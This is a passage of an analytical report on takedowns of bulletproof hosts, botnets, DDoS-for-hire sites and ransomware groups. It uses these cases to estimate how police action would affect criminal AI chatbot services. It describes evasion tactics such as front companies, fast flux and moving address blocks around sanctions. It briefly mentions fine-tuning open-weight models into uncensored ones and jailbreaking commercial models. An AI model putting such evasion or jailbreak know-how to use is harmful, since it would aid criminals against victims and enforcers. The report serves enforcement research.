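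If a legitimate company in the chain finally shuts the server down, the bulletproof host moves the customer. Virtualine, a host that advertised on criminal forums, sold this as an extra service. After an official police request, it would transfer the customer's server to "another shell company not affiliated with Virtualine" and switch it back on, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026).

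Some suppliers would refuse such customers if they knew who they were. Dmytro Rashevskyi, who ran a VPN service (which hides a user's location) for ransomware groups, allegedly avoided refusal by buying infrastructure under two false names (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans*).

Hosts respond to some complaints more than others. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) examines nine years of records that Dutch investigators seized in 2020 from an unnamed host with a bad reputation. The host received 1.3 million abuse reports and notified the client about only 2.6% of them. It almost never reacted to automated reports of break-in attempts, but it acted on 84% of the botnet reports from Spamhaus, which publishes lists of addresses to block. Spamhaus can extend a listing from one address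 to a host's whole network, which prevents all of the host's customers from sending email reliably.

A criminal chatbot would probably cause its host much less trouble. It sends no spam and attacks nobody, since customers copy the phishing emails or malware it writes and use them elsewhere. Spamhaus would have little reason to list the chatbot's address, and victims would not know it existed.

### MaxiDed's accounts

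In May 2018 Dutch and Thai police took down MaxiDed, a bulletproof host registered in Dominica, and arrested its alleged owner and its administrator. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders et al., 2019) analyses the seized database, which covers more than seven years of orders and payments.

MaxiDed ran an online shop where 14 outside merchants offered servers from legitimate hosting companies and ticked boxes to show which kinds of abuse they would tolerate. It had no network or IP addresses of its own. MaxiDed took 20% of each sale and dealt with the customers, who did not know the merchants existed.

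Between 2011 and 2018, 6,782 customers bought a server, and about two-thirds of them bought at least one that openly allowed abuse. They did not pay much extra for it. The median physical server cost $146 a month with abuse allowed and $95 without, and the median virtual server (a share of a physical machine) cost $35 instead of $25. Prices rose more steeply for the activities most likely to bring complaints:

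| Riskiest activity allowed | Median monthly price | Median rental period | Shut down early | Median days lost if shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 91 days | 16% | 10 |
| File sharing, streaming, adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18% | 23 |
| Double VPNs, file-sharing servers | $55 | 90 days | 23% | 28 |
| Gambling, link spam, fake pharmacies | $108 | 61 days | 20% | 13 |
| Scanning the internet for weak computers | $164 | 46 days | 15% | 3 |
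| Faking sender addresses, as in DDoS attacks | $174 | 31 days | 19% | 6 |

Customers paid in advance and got no refund if a hosting company shut down their server, so they limited their losses by renting risky servers for short periods. Losing six days of a $174 server costs about $35, which is too little to drive anyone out of crime. MaxiDed also charged for help. When one customer's server went down after complaints, an administrator demanded a $300 "abuse fee" to turn it back on.

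MaxiDed took in about $3.4 million over the whole period and kept only $280,618, before paying for staff, offices or equipment. It lost money in 2017 and 2018. Its owners made far more, about $4.4 million in profit, from DepFile, a file-sharing site that also carried child sexual abuse material. DepFile's profit was that high partly because it ran on MaxiDed servers and left $399,123 in bills unpaid.

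Noroozian and colleagues conclude that even a small increase in costs might make a host like MaxiDed unsustainable. That is plausible for a host that depends on its rental income, but MaxiDed's owners could have kept it running at a loss as a source of cheap servers for DepFile.

Enforcers have fewer ways to disrupt the supply of servers. MaxiDed's merchants drew on 394 hosting companies. Fifteen of these supplied half of the abuse-tolerant servers that customers bought, but the merchants could have turned to the others. Customers also only ever bought about a fifth of the abuse-tolerant packages on offer. Two merchants listed 89% of those packages. Catching them would have disrupted the supply, but an outsider would have had great difficulty finding them. The researchers checked the public address records for a sample of servers at 22 reputable companies. Only 24% of the records showed that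 the company had passed the address to someone else, and none mentioned MaxiDed.

### Cutting the connection

McColo, a host in San Jose, California, was an easier target for investigators. It ran its own network and served several of the world's largest spam botnets. In November 2008 the journalist Brian Krebs sent evidence of this to the companies that connected McColo to the internet. Two of them, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, cut it off without any arrest or court order, and spam worldwide fell by more than half almost immediately.

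A few days later, McColo got back online for several hours through another provider, long enough for the operators of one botnet to move its controls to servers in Russia. Spam returned to its old level within months.

Upstream pressure still works on hosts that need a particular connection. Level 3, a large network that exchanged traffic with the host in the study by Bijmans and colleagues, forwarded complaints that led to 93 notices to clients. The researchers suspect that the host feared losing the connection. But an upstream provider also carries lawful traffic and may decide to keep a suspicious customer. A host that uses hundreds of suppliers, as MaxiDed did, does not depend on any single connection.

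### Aeza moves its addresses

Governments can back this pressure with sanctions. On July 1, 2025, the US sanctioned Aeza Group, a host based in St. Petersburg, along with four of its leaders, two Russian subsidiaries and a British front company that leased IP addresses to criminals. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* accuses Aeza of hosting ransomware, password-stealing programs and BlackSprut, a Russian drug market.

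The listing froze any property Aeza had in the United States and barred Americans from dealing with the company. An American data centre can't rent it space, and an American bank can't process its payments. The ban also covers any company at least half owned by listed people. Treasury can fine violators even if they didn't know they were dealing with Aeza, so suppliers have a reason to check.

A company with different owners on paper escapes the ban until a government sanctions it too. On July 20, less than three weeks after the sanctions on Aeza, the security company Silent Push saw blocks of Aeza's IP addresses begin moving to a network run by Hypercore, a British company. The US and Britain sanctioned Hypercore on November 19. The Associated Press' *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025) reports that Treasury called Hypercore a front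 for Aeza. The US also sanctioned Aeza's alleged new director and two companies accused of supplying it with technical infrastructure.

Aeza therefore took less than three weeks to start using a front company that gave it about four months of cover. Part of the older network also stayed connected. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* found that aurologic, a German company, was still a main upstream provider for Aeza's British arm after the sanctions. Aurologic defended the relationship by citing low volumes of abuse, its own investigations and its compliance with German law. American sanctions did not oblige it to cut off a customer, as Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric had done voluntarily.

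### Media Land loses its operator

The sanctions of November 19 also covered Media Land, a Russian host run by Alexander Volosovik, known on forums as "Yalishanda". Britain and Australia joined the US in listing it. Its customers included the ransomware groups LockBit and Black Basta, according to the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies*.

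Zach Edwards, an analyst at Silent Push, predicted that Media Land would stay online until the networks that exchanged traffic with it cut it off. He named two of these networks in CyberScoop's *Five Eyes just made life harder for bulletproof hosting providers*: a Russian company and RETN Limited, an internet provider based in Britain. Of the two, Western governments can put pressure only on RETN.

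Volosovik's service was still running five months later. It failed in late April 2026, apparently because of a Russian case. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerges* (2026) cites a record showing that a Moscow court had placed him under house arrest over alleged payment fraud. A customer complained on the forum Exploit that the service had been down for days, and Exploit banned Volosovik.

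The service used fast flux, a technique in which a customer's domain name points to a rotating set of rented machines that relay visitors to the real server. Volosovik rented these machines from 19 hosting companies, so blocking any one of them achieved little.

Intel 471 followed 2,240 customer domains that had been active before the outage. By June:

- 1,156 (52%) still ran on infrastructure linked to Volosovik;
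- 283 (13%) were active elsewhere, including 84 at the large American company Cloudflare;
- 801 (36%) were no longer active.

Intel 471's figure of about 80% staying on his infrastructure covers only the domains still active in June. The arrest may not explain all of the 36% that had disappeared, because many of the domains were probably phishing sites, which often last only days or weeks, and some would have gone anyway. About half of all the domains stayed on his infrastructure, which suggests that someone else was maintaining the machines or that they kept running without him.

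Competitors quickly offered alternatives after the outage. A seller called "reming", who had allegedly resold Volosovik's service, launched a similar one at $80 per domain. Intel 471 expects such newcomers to be less careful at first, which may make them easier to catch.

On July 13, 2026, the EU sanctioned Volosovik, Media Land and its sister company ML Cloud. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service said the sanctions froze their assets in the EU, barred Volosovik from entering it and made doing business with them illegal there. Dutch police warned companies that the ban also covers indirect services. A day later, US prosecutors unsealed a 2024 indictment against Volosovik and two associates, and the State Department offered $10 million for information about the three. These steps make it riskier for a European hosting company to rent Volosovik a relay machine, but Intel 471's count dates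 from June, so it doesn't measure their effect.

### Stark and the 800 servers

Stark Industries Solutions had an even better chance to prepare, because journalists used a leaked document to report the EU's plan to sanction it 12 days in advance. Two Moldovan brothers, Ivan and Iurie Neculiti, had registered the company in Britain two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and it became a major source of pro-Russian DDoS attacks. The EU sanctioned Stark and the brothers on May 20, 2025.

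Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* traces what happened through the records of RIPE NCC, the registry that tracks who holds internet addresses in Europe:

- **April 13:** Most of the address blocks that Stark gave to UFO Hosting, a new Russian company, change hands.
- **May 13:** Five days after the leak, a new Moldovan company called PQ Hosting Plus appears in the registry. It soon takes over Stark's network number.
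- **May 29:** Stark's parent company, PQ.Hosting, announces that it has ceased to exist and that a new brand, THE.Hosting, has its customers and equipment. Address blocks start moving to WorkTitans, a Dutch company that presented itself as a recruitment firm.
- **June 24:** WorkTitans has a network number of its own.

Recorded Future judged the sanctions "largely ineffective" and found no significant or lasting disruption, which it partly blamed on the EU's failure to list PQ.Hosting itself. KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) says that the EU did list PQ.Hosting, but the listing details that Recorded Future reproduces cover only Stark and the brothers.

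On either account, the EU's more basic problem was that its sanctions did not cover Stark's second internet connection, through a Dutch company called MIRhosting. Krebs had identified MIRhosting's role a year before the sanctions. He reported that by September 2025 MIRhosting employees were managing Stark's successor.

On May 18, 2026, Dutch financial investigators arrested Andrey Nesterenko, who runs MIRhosting, and Youssef Zinad, who was linked to WorkTitans. They also searched two data centres and seized more than 800 servers. THE.Hosting told customers that their data was permanently lost, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026).

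The failed sanctions made this raid possible. The two men are accused of making economic resources available, directly or indirectly, to people and companies under EU sanctions. Prosecutors need to prove that the men dealt with a sanctioned party, which is much easier than tying a hosting company to a particular cyberattack. Similarly, in February 2025, the US, Britain and Australia sanctioned another host, Zservers, and Dutch police seized 127 of its servers the same week.

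Nesterenko denies evading sanctions and says the hardware and customers had moved to WorkTitans before the listing. The registry shows address blocks moving nine days after the listing, though equipment and customers could have moved earlier. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe* noted that neither he nor MIRhosting had been convicted of anything.

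MIRhosting paused its service to WorkTitans and said that its other clients were unaffected. The Dutch search could not reach the address blocks that had gone to UFO Hosting in Russia. Some lawful customers probably lost data, since THE.Hosting also sold ordinary servers to the public. The raid did far more damage than the sanctions had, but it came a year later and was possible only because Stark's successor kept its machines in the Netherlands.

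### Virtualine loses its website

Seizing a domain, as Microsoft did in the Storm-2139 case, is easier than raiding a data centre because the server's location doesn't matter. On October 27, 2026, US prosecutors announced that they had seized virtualine.net, the website where Virtualine sold its servers. The host had told forum users that they could do anything illegal on its machines except terrorism and "child contents". Prosecutors say Virtualine kept serving a forum that sold sexual images of children, despite complaints from authorities in three countries and a victim's lawyer.

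The seizure took Virtualine's website but not its servers. The U.S. Department of Justice said in its announcement that Virtualine was still hosting a newer site for the forum's sellers. Martin (2026) points out in *FBI seizes 'bulletproof' hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* that prosecutors did not name the people behind Virtualine or announce charges. Existing customers whose servers still work may barely notice that the website is gone. New customers must find the host another way, but Virtualine already advertised on forums and traded under at least five other names.

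### What an outage would cost an AI service

Suppose a criminal AI service has 300 subscribers paying $55 a month, the price of the middle plan in the Luciferus forum post. It takes in $16,500 a month, or about $550 a day. If police seize its server, and the operator needs five days to set up another and refunds customers for those days, he loses about $2,750, plus any rent he had paid in advance.

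This assumes that he has a copy of the weights somewhere else. If he doesn't, he can download an open-weight model again and repeat his changes. If the changes cost him the $4,400 that Anthropic's researchers spent on GLM-5.3, he would lose roughly $7,150 in total, plus the income he misses while he does the work. A model fine-tuned on his own malware collection would be harder to replace if the collection was on the same server.

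Losing customers could cost him more than the outage. If a fifth of the subscribers left for good, he would lose $3,300 a month. After Volosovik disappeared, his customers talked of leaving, and Intel 471 thinks this may have had more to do with lost confidence than with technical failures.

Monthly seizures that each caused a five-day outage would reduce the operator's revenue by a sixth. But a year passed between the EU's action against Stark and the Dutch raid, and police are unlikely to manage a seizure every month against a service of this size.

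Seized servers can be valuable as evidence. MaxiDed's database held customer accounts, payments and messages, and police had tapped its main server for more than two years before the raid. An AI service's server might also hold its customers' prompts, which would show what those customers had been planning.

It is still unclear whether criminal AI services run their models on bulletproof hosts. Intel 471's list of what these hosts commonly carry includes ransomware leak sites, phishing pages, stolen-card shops and spam systems, but no AI services. This omission is weak evidence that AI services don't use these hosts, because a chatbot looks like any other website from outside. The public evidence on Luciferus also doesn't establish where its model runs.

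Hardware is one reason for doubt. A large model needs specialised processors, while the one MaxiDed package that Noroozian and colleagues reproduce, from before 2019, had an ordinary Intel server chip. Such a machine could run a small model slowly, or a wrapper easily, since a wrapper has no model of its own. An operator with a large model might keep the website on a bulletproof server and run the model on processors rented elsewhere under a false name. Police who seized the bulletproof server would then take down the website but leave the model running.

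## What botnet and DDoS-for-hire takedowns achieved

For two decades, police and technology companies have been taking down criminal servers, many of them belonging to botnets or DDoS-for-hire sites. No one appears to have measured what happens after a criminal AI service is taken down, so these older cases are the best guide to what such a takedown would achieve.

### How police take over a botnet

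The computers in a botnet usually belong to people who don't know about the infection. Malware on each computer regularly contacts a command server for the operator's orders, such as to send spam or install ransomware. If that server goes offline, the computers stay infected but the operator can't use them.

Police can seize a botnet's command server if it is in a country that cooperates. They can also get the company that manages the server's domain name to point the name at a machine the police control, a method called sinkholing. The infected computers then contact that machine, which lets police count them and warn their owners, although the malware remains on the computers. Operators prepare for this by spreading their command servers over several countries and building backup addresses into the malware.

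Police who control a working command server can use the botnet's update system to send out a program that removes the malware. This means running software on private computers without the owners' consent. The FBI obtained a court's permission before it did this to the Qakbot botnet in 2023.

### Emotet and TrickBot

The Emotet botnet spread mainly through email attachments, and its operators sold access to the infected computers to other gangs. In January 2021 an operation involving eight countries took over its servers. German police then sent the infected computers a version of Emotet that contacted only a police server and would delete itself on April 25. Emotet did not return until mid-November, about ten months after the takedown, and its operators needed the help of another botnet, TrickBot, whose infected computers began downloading a new version of Emotet.

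TrickBot survived a takedown in October 2020, when Microsoft obtained a US court order against it and identified 69 core servers. Within about a week, Microsoft and its partners had disabled 62 of these and 58 of the 59 replacements that the operators tried to add, or 94% of the total. TrickBot was still infecting new computers weeks later, and its operators kept it going until early 2022. *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025) lists it as a target again in May 2025.

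Emotet's operators probably took longer to recover because they lost the infected computers as well as the servers. The Qakbot takedown was less encouraging. In August 2023 the FBI found about 700,000 infected computers and sent out a program to remove the malware, but by December criminals were emailing a new version to victims. Qakbot, too, was a target in May 2025.

### Operation Endgame

Since May 2024, police in Europe and North America have coordinated many of their takedowns under the name Operation Endgame. The operation mainly targets malware that ransomware gangs use to gain initial access to a network. The police describe the earlier phases in Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*, and Otto (2026) covers the latest in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*.

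| Phase | Main targets | Result announced |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | TrickBot, Bumblebee, Smokeloader and others | Over 100 servers, 2,000 domains, four arrests |
| May 2025 | TrickBot, Bumblebee, Qakbot, DanaBot and others | About 300 servers, 650 domains, arrest warrants for 20 people |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 servers, one arrest |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 servers, 142 domains |
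| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 servers, 257 domains |

These totals measure how much work the police did, but they are little evidence of how much crime that work prevented. Police targeted TrickBot and Bumblebee in two consecutive years, and DanaBot was infecting computers again about six months after the May 2025 action.

Police acted against SocGholish between June 15 and 19, 2026, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). SocGholish's operators hack ordinary websites built with WordPress, a publishing program, and show visitors a fake browser update that contains malware. Police took down 106 servers and domains and cleaned 14,971 infected websites. But login details for 1.4 million WordPress sites have leaked, so unless the owners change their passwords, the operators could infect about 90 times as many sites as police cleaned. Dutch police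 called the action a beginning, and there is no clear public record yet of whether SocGholish has recovered.

StealC, which copies passwords from infected computers, came back within months of a police takedown. Politie's *Operation Endgame* reports that in June police found more than 24 million logins from 384,000 computers on the servers of StealC and Amadey. *StealC Malware Returns as Stadia RAT After Operation Endgame Takedown* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that StealC had returned under the name Stadia RAT by late October. In November police took down another 102 of its servers.

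German investigators traced StealC's rebuilt network to Virtualine, the bulletproof host whose website US prosecutors had seized two weeks earlier. Martin (2026) reports in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* that police made no arrests and seized no cryptocurrency in the November action. StealC's operators have therefore lost their servers twice but are still free to rebuild them.

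### Lumma

Lumma, another password stealer that criminals rent by subscription, recovered faster. In May 2025 Microsoft and police in several countries took down or blocked 2,300 of its domains. They also took control of the panel its customers used to manage their attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *Lumma Stealer Malware Returns After Takedown Attempt*. Lumma's operators said on criminal forums that someone had remotely wiped their main server but that police had not seized it.

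Cybersecurity Help's *Lumma infostealer returns after May police crackdown* reports that the malware showed signs of recovery in early June and was nearly back to normal activity by July. Trend Micro, the security company behind much of the data, also reports in *Back to Business* that the number of targeted accounts rose again between June and July. Recovery therefore took about two months. CyberInsider reports that the operators had quickly moved to bulletproof hosts.

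Later that year, someone published the identities of Lumma's alleged core members. Lumma's activity fell markedly, but Trend Micro saw it climb again from the week of October 20. The exposure affected customers as well as staff, and many customers moved to rival products, including StealC, which police had to take down twice the following year.

Password stealers probably recover faster than Emotet did because they depend less on keeping control of infected computers. The malware can copy a victim's passwords the first time it runs, and the operator can sell them even if the owner cleans the computer the next day. The operator mainly needs a working server and customers who keep finding new victims.

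### How researchers count DDoS attacks

The effects of action against DDoS-for-hire sites are easier to measure because outsiders can record traces of the attacks. The sites, also called booters, typically charge $10 to $20 a month for attacks that can knock a home internet connection or an unprotected website offline. Customers include gamers who want to disconnect their opponents and teenagers who want to disrupt online exams.

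Many attacks use a technique called reflection. The attacker sends a small request to a badly configured server and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the server sends a much larger reply to the victim. Researchers at Cambridge run decoy servers that look suitable for this. When a booter tries to use one, the researchers record the forged address to identify the victim.

*Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, analysed five years of these records, up to 2019, and collected the running totals of attacks that many booters display on their websites. Booter owners have a reason to exaggerate, but statistical tests found little sign of invented figures among the largest sites, and the number of attacks they reported fell at the same times as the number the decoys recorded.

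Comparing the weeks before and after a police action would be misleading, because attacks were growing by about 1% a week and varied with the school holidays. The researchers therefore modelled what each week's count should have been:

log(expected attacks) = constant + long-term trend + season + effect of the event

If the effect of an event is *b*, attacks changed by e^*b* − 1 compared with what the model would otherwise predict. For the FBI's action in December 2018, *b* was −0.393, which works out at 32% fewer attacks. Five events between June 2016 and April 2019 coincided with a statistically significant drop:

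| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of an author of the Mirai botnet, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

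The researchers first found the periods when attacks fell below the number their model predicted and then matched them to known events, which makes it easier to credit the wrong cause. Differences between countries support some of the matches. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on the US fell by 24% and attacks on Germany by 29%, but attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%. Dutch police had led the operation, and the researchers suspect retaliation.

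### Arrests and sentences

The largest drop in the table followed the sentencing of the Mirai author, but it is poor evidence that punishment deters. The sentence was six months of home confinement, and Collier and colleagues warn that other events were disrupting the market at the time. Attacks didn't fall significantly in Russia, France or the Netherlands. There was also no significant drop in April 2017, when a British court sentenced the operator of the booter Titaniumstresser to two years in custody. Collier and colleagues conclude that publicity about court cases has no consistent effect.

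The effect of arrests is harder to isolate. In December 2016, police in more than a dozen countries arrested 34 people and questioned and cautioned 101 in an action against booter customers. The arrests came during the 13 weeks after Hack Forums closed its booter section, so they may have contributed to that drop. In 2018, police combined arrests with seizures. An arrest at least stops the same operator from opening a new site the next day, but the study does not establish whether a takedown needs an arrest to have much effect.

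In slides about the study, Collier and colleagues suggest targeting the people who manage the booters' servers. Managing the servers takes some technical skill but is tedious and carries little status, so these workers may be easier to discourage than the owners.

### One large site or many sites at once

Webstresser was the biggest booter when police seized it, and some smaller booters probably sold attacks that it carried out. Even so, attacks did not drop until two weeks after the seizure, and the drop lasted three weeks.

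The FBI's action in December 2018 took seven booters offline, including two of the three largest. New ones appeared but attracted little business at first, and growth resumed only in March, when one of the closed sites returned under a similar name. The third large booter ended up with about 60% of the market. Closing the Hack Forums section removed the place where customers compared booters, and attacks stayed down for 13 weeks even though the closure took no booter offline. Preventing customers from finding a working service seems to hurt this trade more than removing its leading supplier.

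On December 14, 2022, police repeated the 2018 action on a larger scale. They seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating, and arrested six people in the US and one in Britain. On May 5, 2023, they seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December.

Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, had unusually good access to evidence of the results. Some of them had helped the police choose targets, and the seized domains redirected visitors to a page that the researchers ran, so they could log 20.7 million requests from people and programs still trying to reach the booters. Their conclusions about the operation are mostly unflattering, even though their involvement may have given them a reason to praise it.

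After the first wave of seizures, 25 of the 48 booters came back, half of them within 19 hours. The other 23 did not return, and two of their owners openly tried to sell their domains or code. After the second wave, all 11 booters came back, in a median of 42 hours. The operators had practice by then, and those whose sites police had seized twice typically had a new domain working within an hour of registering it.

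Returning quickly did not bring the customers back. The replacement domains attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones had. But people went on launching attacks. The researchers used four sources to measure what happened after the first wave:

| Source | Weekly attacks before and after | Change after allowing for trend and season |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge decoy servers | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% |
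| AmpPot, another decoy network | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% |
| Alerts from Netscout's customers, reflection-type attacks | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% |

The last column applies the formula from the 2019 study to the model's results. The two decoy networks record only reflection attacks, which are typical of booters. The booters' own totals cover every type of attack and may better reflect how much business the trade lost.

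All four sources show a recovery within about six weeks. Some of the drop may have been unrelated to the police action, since two sources also recorded a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The second wave of takedowns had no significant effect in any of the four.

The two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, kept operating through both waves of takedowns. Smaller new sites made up the rest of the recovery. Customers also knew of other booters to try. About a quarter of visitors to seized domains tried more than one of them, and that share doesn't include anyone who went straight to a booter that was still working.

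The campaign, which included some fake sites run by police, may have had a slower effect on attitudes. In earlier years, people on Hack Forums mostly mocked the skills of British police. By 2023, some were worried about arrest, and fewer claimed that booters were legal. Most customers took few precautions, since only about 2% of visits came through a known proxy or VPN.

### Advertising to would-be customers

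From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency used Google adverts to warn young people in the UK who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. The campaign was the cheapest measure in the 2019 study and, according to Vu and colleagues, cost only a few thousand pounds.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on the UK with attacks on the US, which had followed a similar pattern. On an index that started at 100 for each country, the UK trend line had a slope of 3.2 during 2017 and the US line 5.3. During the advertising campaign, the UK slope fell to −0.1 while the US slope rose to 6.8. Attacks on the UK began growing again a few months after the adverts stopped.

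The advertising campaign started just after a British teenager was sentenced in the vDOS case, and the sentencing could explain part of the change. But the sentencing coincided with a drop in UK attacks that lasted only three weeks, while the adverts coincided with about half a year in which attacks did not grow. Similar police adverts in other European countries had mixed results.

The researchers think the adverts worked by stopping newcomers, many of whom believed booting was harmless and more or less legal. People who already used booters had probably heard the warnings before.

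### How a criminal AI service compares

Lumma's recovery, which took about two months, is a better guide than Emotet's ten-month absence to how soon a self-hosted AI service could return after a takedown. Lumma's operators mainly had to replace servers and domains. An AI operator can restart from a backup of the weights, whereas a botnet operator who loses his infected computers has to infect new ones.

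DDoS-for-hire sites resemble criminal AI services even more closely. They sell cheap subscriptions to people who often couldn't launch attacks themselves, and they keep in touch with customers on Telegram. Some are only shopfronts for another site's equipment. Ten suppliers handled 97% of the automated requests that Vu and colleagues recorded, so seizing one of them could affect many shopfronts. Police investigating several AI services with different names should check whether they all rely on the same server or commercial account.

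The booter results also suggest that an AI service could lose far more customers than the fifth assumed in the earlier example of 300 subscribers paying $55 a month. If the service returned within a day but lost 80% of its subscribers, its monthly revenue would fall from $16,500 to $3,300. The loss would probably be smaller, because website visits are not subscriptions and paying customers can learn the new address on Telegram.

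In other ways the comparison is too optimistic. A booter's customers need it to be online for each attack, but a customer of an AI service can keep using the malware or phishing emails it has already written after police seize the server. They can also download an uncensored model for free or try to jailbreak a commercial one. Some customers won't manage this, but anyone with a capable computer and some patience has an alternative that most booter customers lack.

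The customers may also be harder to deter. Luciferus advertised on Exploit, where buyers know they are breaking the law, while many booter customers were teenagers who didn't know they were. Collier and colleagues cite research that found sales on online drug markets rose after heavily publicised sentences. Warning adverts might still reach curious beginners who search for WormGPT, and would cost little to try. They would have to warn against phishing, fraud or breaking into computers rather than against using an uncensored model.

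Police would also struggle to tell whether a takedown had worked. Decoy servers cannot count the phishing emails a private chatbot writes, and an email rarely shows which model produced it. Researchers could track visits to the sellers' websites and activity in their Telegram channels, as Vu and colleagues did for booters, but they would need to start well before the police act. Even then, a fall in visits would not prove a fall in crime. In the booter case, attacks returned to normal in six weeks even though visits to the seized sites never recovered.

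## What action against ransomware groups achieved

Police have run some of their most ambitious operations against ransomware groups. Investigators hid inside one group's systems for six months and used another group's website against its members. The results are easier to track than they would be for a chatbot seller, because ransomware groups publicly name victims who won't pay and collect most ransoms in Bitcoin, which researchers can trace.

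### Developers, affiliates and suppliers

A large ransomware group works much like a franchise. Its developers write the program that encrypts a victim's files, making them unreadable without a key, and run the website where victims negotiate. Affiliates break into companies and install the program. They usually keep about 80% of each ransom and give the developers the rest.

Ransomware groups buy help from outsiders. Initial access vendors gain lasting access to company networks and sell it, according to *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), a report by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. Bulletproof hosts rent out servers, and money launderers turn the bitcoin into cash. Conti, once one of the biggest groups, also had finance and human resources departments, according to leaked chats described in Intel 471's *How Offensive Action is Countering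 Ransomware*.

In a typical attack, the affiliate copies the victim's files before encrypting them. The group then demands payment for the key and for a promise to delete the copies. If the victim refuses, the group posts the victim's name, and later the data, on a leak site. *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, cites their earlier finding that victims will pay 5.5 times as much when the attackers have also stolen data.

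The ransomware business depends on trust between strangers. A victim must believe the decryption key will work, and an affiliate must believe the developers won't keep his share or lead the police to him.

### Hive

By January 2023, Hive had attacked more than 1,500 organisations, including hospitals and schools. In July 2022, the FBI had secretly entered the control panel where affiliates managed their attacks, which gave agents access to victims' decryption keys. Over the next six months, agents gave keys to more than 300 victims who were under attack and to over 1,000 earlier ones. The FBI director said only about a fifth of Hive's victims had reported the crime, but access to the panel let agents help companies that hadn't.

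The FBI estimated the savings at $130 million. That figure is the total of the ransoms demanded. The real savings were probably smaller, because some victims would have negotiated lower payments or restored their files from backups.

In January 2023 the FBI and its German and Dutch partners seized Hive's servers and websites. The FBI also obtained records on about 250 affiliates, according to Intel 471. Hive never posted another victim. About nine months later a group called Hunters International appeared, using Hive's code, which Hive's operators said they had sold. Meurs and colleagues count Hive as finished because the two groups seemed separate.

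The rest of the ransomware trade still grew, and FinCEN recorded about $1.1 billion in ransomware payments in 2023, the highest total on record and 77% more than in 2022. The infiltration greatly helped the victims who received decryption keys, but the payment totals provide no evidence that closing Hive reduced ransomware overall.

### LockBit

LockBit was the largest ransomware group in early 2024, with 20% to 30% of all victims named on leak sites, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026). Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) led Operation Cronos against it, with the FBI and police from several other countries.

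LockBit's sites went down on February 19, 2024. The next day, its leak site displayed a notice that police controlled it, according to the security consultancy S-RM (2025). Police had also taken 34 servers and more than 1,000 decryption keys, arrested two people, and frozen over 200 cryptocurrency accounts.

The NCA then posted announcements about LockBit on the group's leak site, with countdown clocks like the ones LockBit had used when it listed victims there. Affiliates who logged in saw a message addressed to their username, which said that police had their chats and records of their attacks.

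LockBit's leader, known as LockBitSupp, had the group running again at a new address within days. On February 24 he admitted on a criminal forum that he had neglected security and blamed a flaw in PHP, the language his sites used, according to Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs*. The next day he threatened revenge attacks on governments.

On May 5 police brought the seized sites back online with new countdowns. Two days later they said LockBitSupp was Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and the US, Britain and Australia sanctioned him. The US also charged him and offered up to $10 million for information about him. LockBitSupp denied being Khoroshev.

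The sanctions also discourage victims from paying, since an American company that sends money to a sanctioned person risks a penalty. RUSI (2025), a British security think tank, consulted 35 specialists on ransomware sanctions and describes significant challenges in designing and enforcing them. One challenge is timing. Meurs and colleagues found that four of the five sanctions they studied hit groups that had already stopped or changed their names. The fifth hit LockBit while it was still operating.

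The NCA said LockBit had 194 affiliates before the operation and 69 by May, and that its monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. The NCA was judging its own work, but LockBit's later history supports the agency's assessment. In May 2025 an unknown hacker leaked the group's database. By mid-2025, LockBit had stopped naming new victims, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025).

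LockBit came back in September 2025 with a new version, LockBit 5.0, and asked new affiliates for a deposit of about $500. In the first quarter of 2026 it named 163 victims, which made it the fourth-largest group. The comeback seems to have faded since. RansomLook's *Lockbit5*, a public tracker, showed only 18 posts in the 30 days to August 22, 2026, compared with an average of nearly 80 a month in the 20 months before the takedown.

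More than half of LockBit's victims used to be American, but in early 2026 only about 21% were, and Italy, Brazil and Turkey made up a larger share than before. Check Point Research suspects that LockBit is avoiding the countries that pursue it, though it may instead have recruited affiliates with access to different networks. If Check Point is right, the operation against LockBit moved some of the harm to other countries.

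### How often groups stop

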